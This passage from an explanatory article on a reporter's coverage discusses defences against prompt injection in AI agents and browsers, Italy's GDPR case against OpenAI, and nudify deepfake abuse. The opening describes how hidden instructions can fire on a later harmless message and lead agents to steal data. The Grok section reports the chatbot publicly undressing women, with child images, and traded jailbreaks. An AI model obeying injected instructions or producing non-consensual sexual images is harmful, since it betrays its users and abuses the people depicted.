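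Asking for confirmation is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it can work even when the model has been fooled. A user who asked about next week's meetings has good reason to refuse if Gemini asks to open a window. Detection software has to recognise the attack, and attackers can reword a prompt or hide it in a picture. Attackers have also found a way round a defence that stops an agent from changing its plan after it reads untrusted material. As Brodt and colleagues explain, the hidden instruction can take effect when the user next sends an ordinary message, such as a thank-you.

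Confirmations also have a drawback, because people use agents to save time and an agent that asks permission for everything saves very little. Cohen and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with Morris II. An assistant that stopped storing new emails would stop the worm from spreading, but its replies would gradually become out of date.

By August 2026, the problem also affected web browsers with built-in AI agents, which can act on any site where the user is logged in. At the Black Hat security conference, Zenity's researchers showed that browsers and browser agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity were vulnerable to prompt injection, according to OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026). Text hidden in ordinary content could lead an agent to steal data or take over the user's accounts. Zenity reported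 that some companies patched their products quickly, while others considered the behaviour intended, as Google had when first told about Morris II.

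## What has he reported about AI, personal data and deepfake abuse?

The Imprompter and AgentFlayer attacks made chatbots leak their users' private data. Burgess also covers harms that don't require an attack. Companies train chatbots on personal data, and "nudify" services turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. His byline is on WIRED's April 2026 investigation into deepfake nudes in schools. Other writers cite WIRED's earlier stories on nudify services without naming a reporter. Burgess reports on data regulation too, and Europe's main dispute over chatbots and privacy began in Italy.

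### ChatGPT and the GDPR

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. OpenAI warned everyone who might be affected, including 440 people in Italy. Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, learned of the bug from press reports and opened an investigation, which soon covered much more than the bug.

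The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which allows an organisation to use data without asking, unless people's rights outweigh its reasons. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages, according to the regulator's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). That data included information about people who had never used ChatGPT, and OpenAI didn't tell them about this in its privacy policy.

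On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI lacked a legal basis and had not provided information, that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing kept out children under 13, whom OpenAI's own rules excluded. In April it set nine conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI published a fuller privacy notice, offered forms for objecting to training or requesting deletion, and began asking users their age. The Garante accepted these changes on 28 April, according to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025).

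The dispute over legal basis was largely about timing. OpenAI relied on legitimate interest, but the Garante found no proof that it had chosen any legal basis before it started training. The first draft of OpenAI's assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and hadn't expected it to become a popular consumer product. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service. This helps explain the late paperwork, but it's a weak excuse by February, when OpenAI had already introduced a paid subscription.

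Correcting false information is harder because an LLM doesn't keep a separate record about each person that someone can edit. The Garante asked for a way to correct false information or, if that was technically impossible, to delete the person's data. OpenAI said it corrected errors where it could, for example by training the model further, and otherwise kept the information out of ChatGPT's answers. Blocking an answer stops ChatGPT from repeating a falsehood, but the model may still contain the data behind it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated personal data from earlier training. OpenAI told the Garante that it left out websites with large amounts of personal data but couldn't exclude all personal information because models need some to learn how language works.

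To check ages, OpenAI first asked new users for their date of birth, which a child can easily make up. It later hired Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie, scan an identity document or check a credit card. Yoti would pass on only the result and a session number. The selfie method had an average error of 1.79 years, so it could misjudge children close to the age limit.

### The fine and the appeal

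In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it believed its practices complied with the law. In November the regulator fined it €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign about ChatGPT's use of data. OpenAI appealed. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the company called the decision "disproportionate".

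The Court of Rome (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge considered only which country's regulator had the power to act, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company whose service crosses EU borders normally answers to a lead regulator, the one in the country where it has its main EU office. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante began proceedings. The Garante argued it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The judge relied on 2019 guidance from the EU's data protection board, under which an unfinished case moves to the new lead regulator. Other national regulators had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

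PPC Land, a trade publication, called the penalty the only GDPR fine imposed on a generative AI launch. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) had questioned its size because it was close to the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a company known for mass biometric surveillance. But the commentator found the violations "difficult to contest on the merits".

The allegations will presumably pass to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The commission has since dealt with a newer form of the same problem. It announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, that after it intervened, several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages collected through AI agents. It was especially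 concerned about people who write to someone with an agent and don't know that the agent can read their messages. Like the people whose web pages helped train ChatGPT, they never chose to use the product.

### What nudify services do

A nudify service turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, or a short video, of them. In 2017, people made such images mostly of famous women, using face-swapping software that required some technical skill. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that one ordinary photo and a few minutes are now enough. The researchers avoid the common term "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" suggests that the person shown consented.

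The victims are mostly women and girls. Jarvis reports in *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* that an investigator at the research group CIR reviewed a number of Telegram bots in June 2026, and all of them advertised images of female bodies. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that a desire for control and power was a more fundamental motive than sexual gratification, and that many users posted the images publicly to humiliate the person in them. Some victims withdraw from online life for fear of more harassment.

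Ordinary people are now common targets. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual images and videos from 41 days of posts on one anonymous forum. They found that 55.8% showed non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The rise is probably smaller than it looks, because a major site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities, while this forum lets users request anyone. The software that sorted celebrities from other people was also only 88% accurate in a test on 100 images. The study still shows that non-celebrities make up a large share of the forum's victims.

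### Counting bots, websites and schools

WIRED published "Millions of People Are Using Abusive AI 'Nudify' Bots on Telegram" on 15 October 2024, according to the OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024). A Telegram bot is a program that people use by messaging it in the app. WIRED found at least 50 bots that claimed to make explicit images or videos, and the monthly user counts they displayed added up to more than 4 million.

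That total probably counts some people more than once, since one person can use several bots. It may also include people who opened a bot but never made an image. But it leaves out any bots WIRED missed, and it doesn't measure how many people the bots harmed, because one user might target a whole class.

Removing a bot from Telegram often achieves little, because the operator's software, customers and payment arrangements can all survive. Jarvis found bots with numbered names, which suggested that operators had replaced one after another. Many bots directed users to a permanent website where they could find the next one, and gave them credits for recruiting others. Some operators may not run their own image generator, since WIRED reported in January 2026 that some large deepfake websites let other services use theirs.

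In July 2025 WIRED covered an analysis of 85 nudify websites by the researcher Santiago Lakatos and Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator. They reviewed the sites by hand and used outside data to estimate traffic and income. Ding and colleagues put the business's value at more than $36 million, based on that analysis. The estimate covers only websites, not phone apps or Telegram bots. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, later found dozens of apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could undress people in photos, with combined revenue of $117 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of those apps may have other uses that people pay for.

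Lakatos and Mantzarlis found signs in the websites' code that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services to 62 of the 85, and that 53 let people sign in with a Google account. Despite the publicity, ten of the leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator. Meta sued the company behind one group of nudify services that June, but Meta's platforms still ran at least 9,156 advertisements for such tools from 10 September.

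In his April 2026 story, "The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought", Burgess reported that deepfake nudes had affected nearly 90 schools and 600 students worldwide, according to Ding and colleagues. The true numbers are almost certainly much higher, because victims may not know about an image, and those who do may not report it. Jarvis cites reporting that deepfake abuse on Telegram affected more than 500 schools and universities in South Korea alone in 2024. In a Save the Children survey in Spain, one in five young people said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them before they turned 18.

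Some schools have responded by letting students remove their photos from yearbooks. This may deny an abuser one picture, but the victim has to give up a place in the yearbook. Courts have also acted against the people who make the images. In Almendralejo, Spain, where more than 20 schoolgirls were targeted in 2023, a youth court convicted 15 minors and gave them probation and education measures.

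### Grok

In late December 2025, many X users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photos or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly in replies. 404 Media had already reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in photos publicly on X. The WIRED articles that Ding and colleagues cite on Grok and similar chatbots are by reporters other than Burgess. Caroline Haskins asked why app stores still carried Grok and X, and Reece Rogers reported that ChatGPT and Gemini could also put women in photos into bikinis.

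Estimates of the scale vary. Bloomberg reported that Grok produced more than 6,700 images an hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 11,000 an hour. These included 23,000 images of children. Neither figure measures how many different people appeared in the images.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, but journalists found that anyone could still use the feature through Grok's website and app. NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

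### Products that work as intended

When someone hides a prompt in a document to make ChatGPT do something OpenAI never intended, OpenAI and its users both want a fix. The owner and customers of a nudify service both want the images it makes, so the person in the photo can't rely on the owner to fix anything. Grok falls between these cases. Some users traded jailbreaks for it on Telegram, but others got what they wanted just by asking, and in those cases xAI was responsible for what it let Grok do.

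Lawmakers have mostly targeted the people who make or share the images. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a report. This requirement took effect a year later and applies only once an image has been posted. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make these images. Arkansas's lets the state sue the developer of any image generator used to make them if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards, which makes it better suited to a general product such as Grok. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a ban on operating nudify services, but it doesn't cover the AI models behind them.

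The UK has made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. Jarvis found that many nudify websites were blocked there, but that their Telegram bots still worked and people could get round the blocks with a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Pressuring the companies that nudify services depend on looks more promising. In May 2025, a deepfake site with over 650,000 users closed after a service provider permanently cut it off. By June 2026, nudify apps that ISD had found earlier no longer appeared in app store searches for the same terms. In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving such businesses and search engines to steer people away from them.

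But many people don't need a nudify service, because they can run a model on their own computer without a host, an app store or a payment company. Cui and colleagues found that freely downloadable models produced much of the material on the forum they studied, and that one family of these models produced about two-thirds of the videos.
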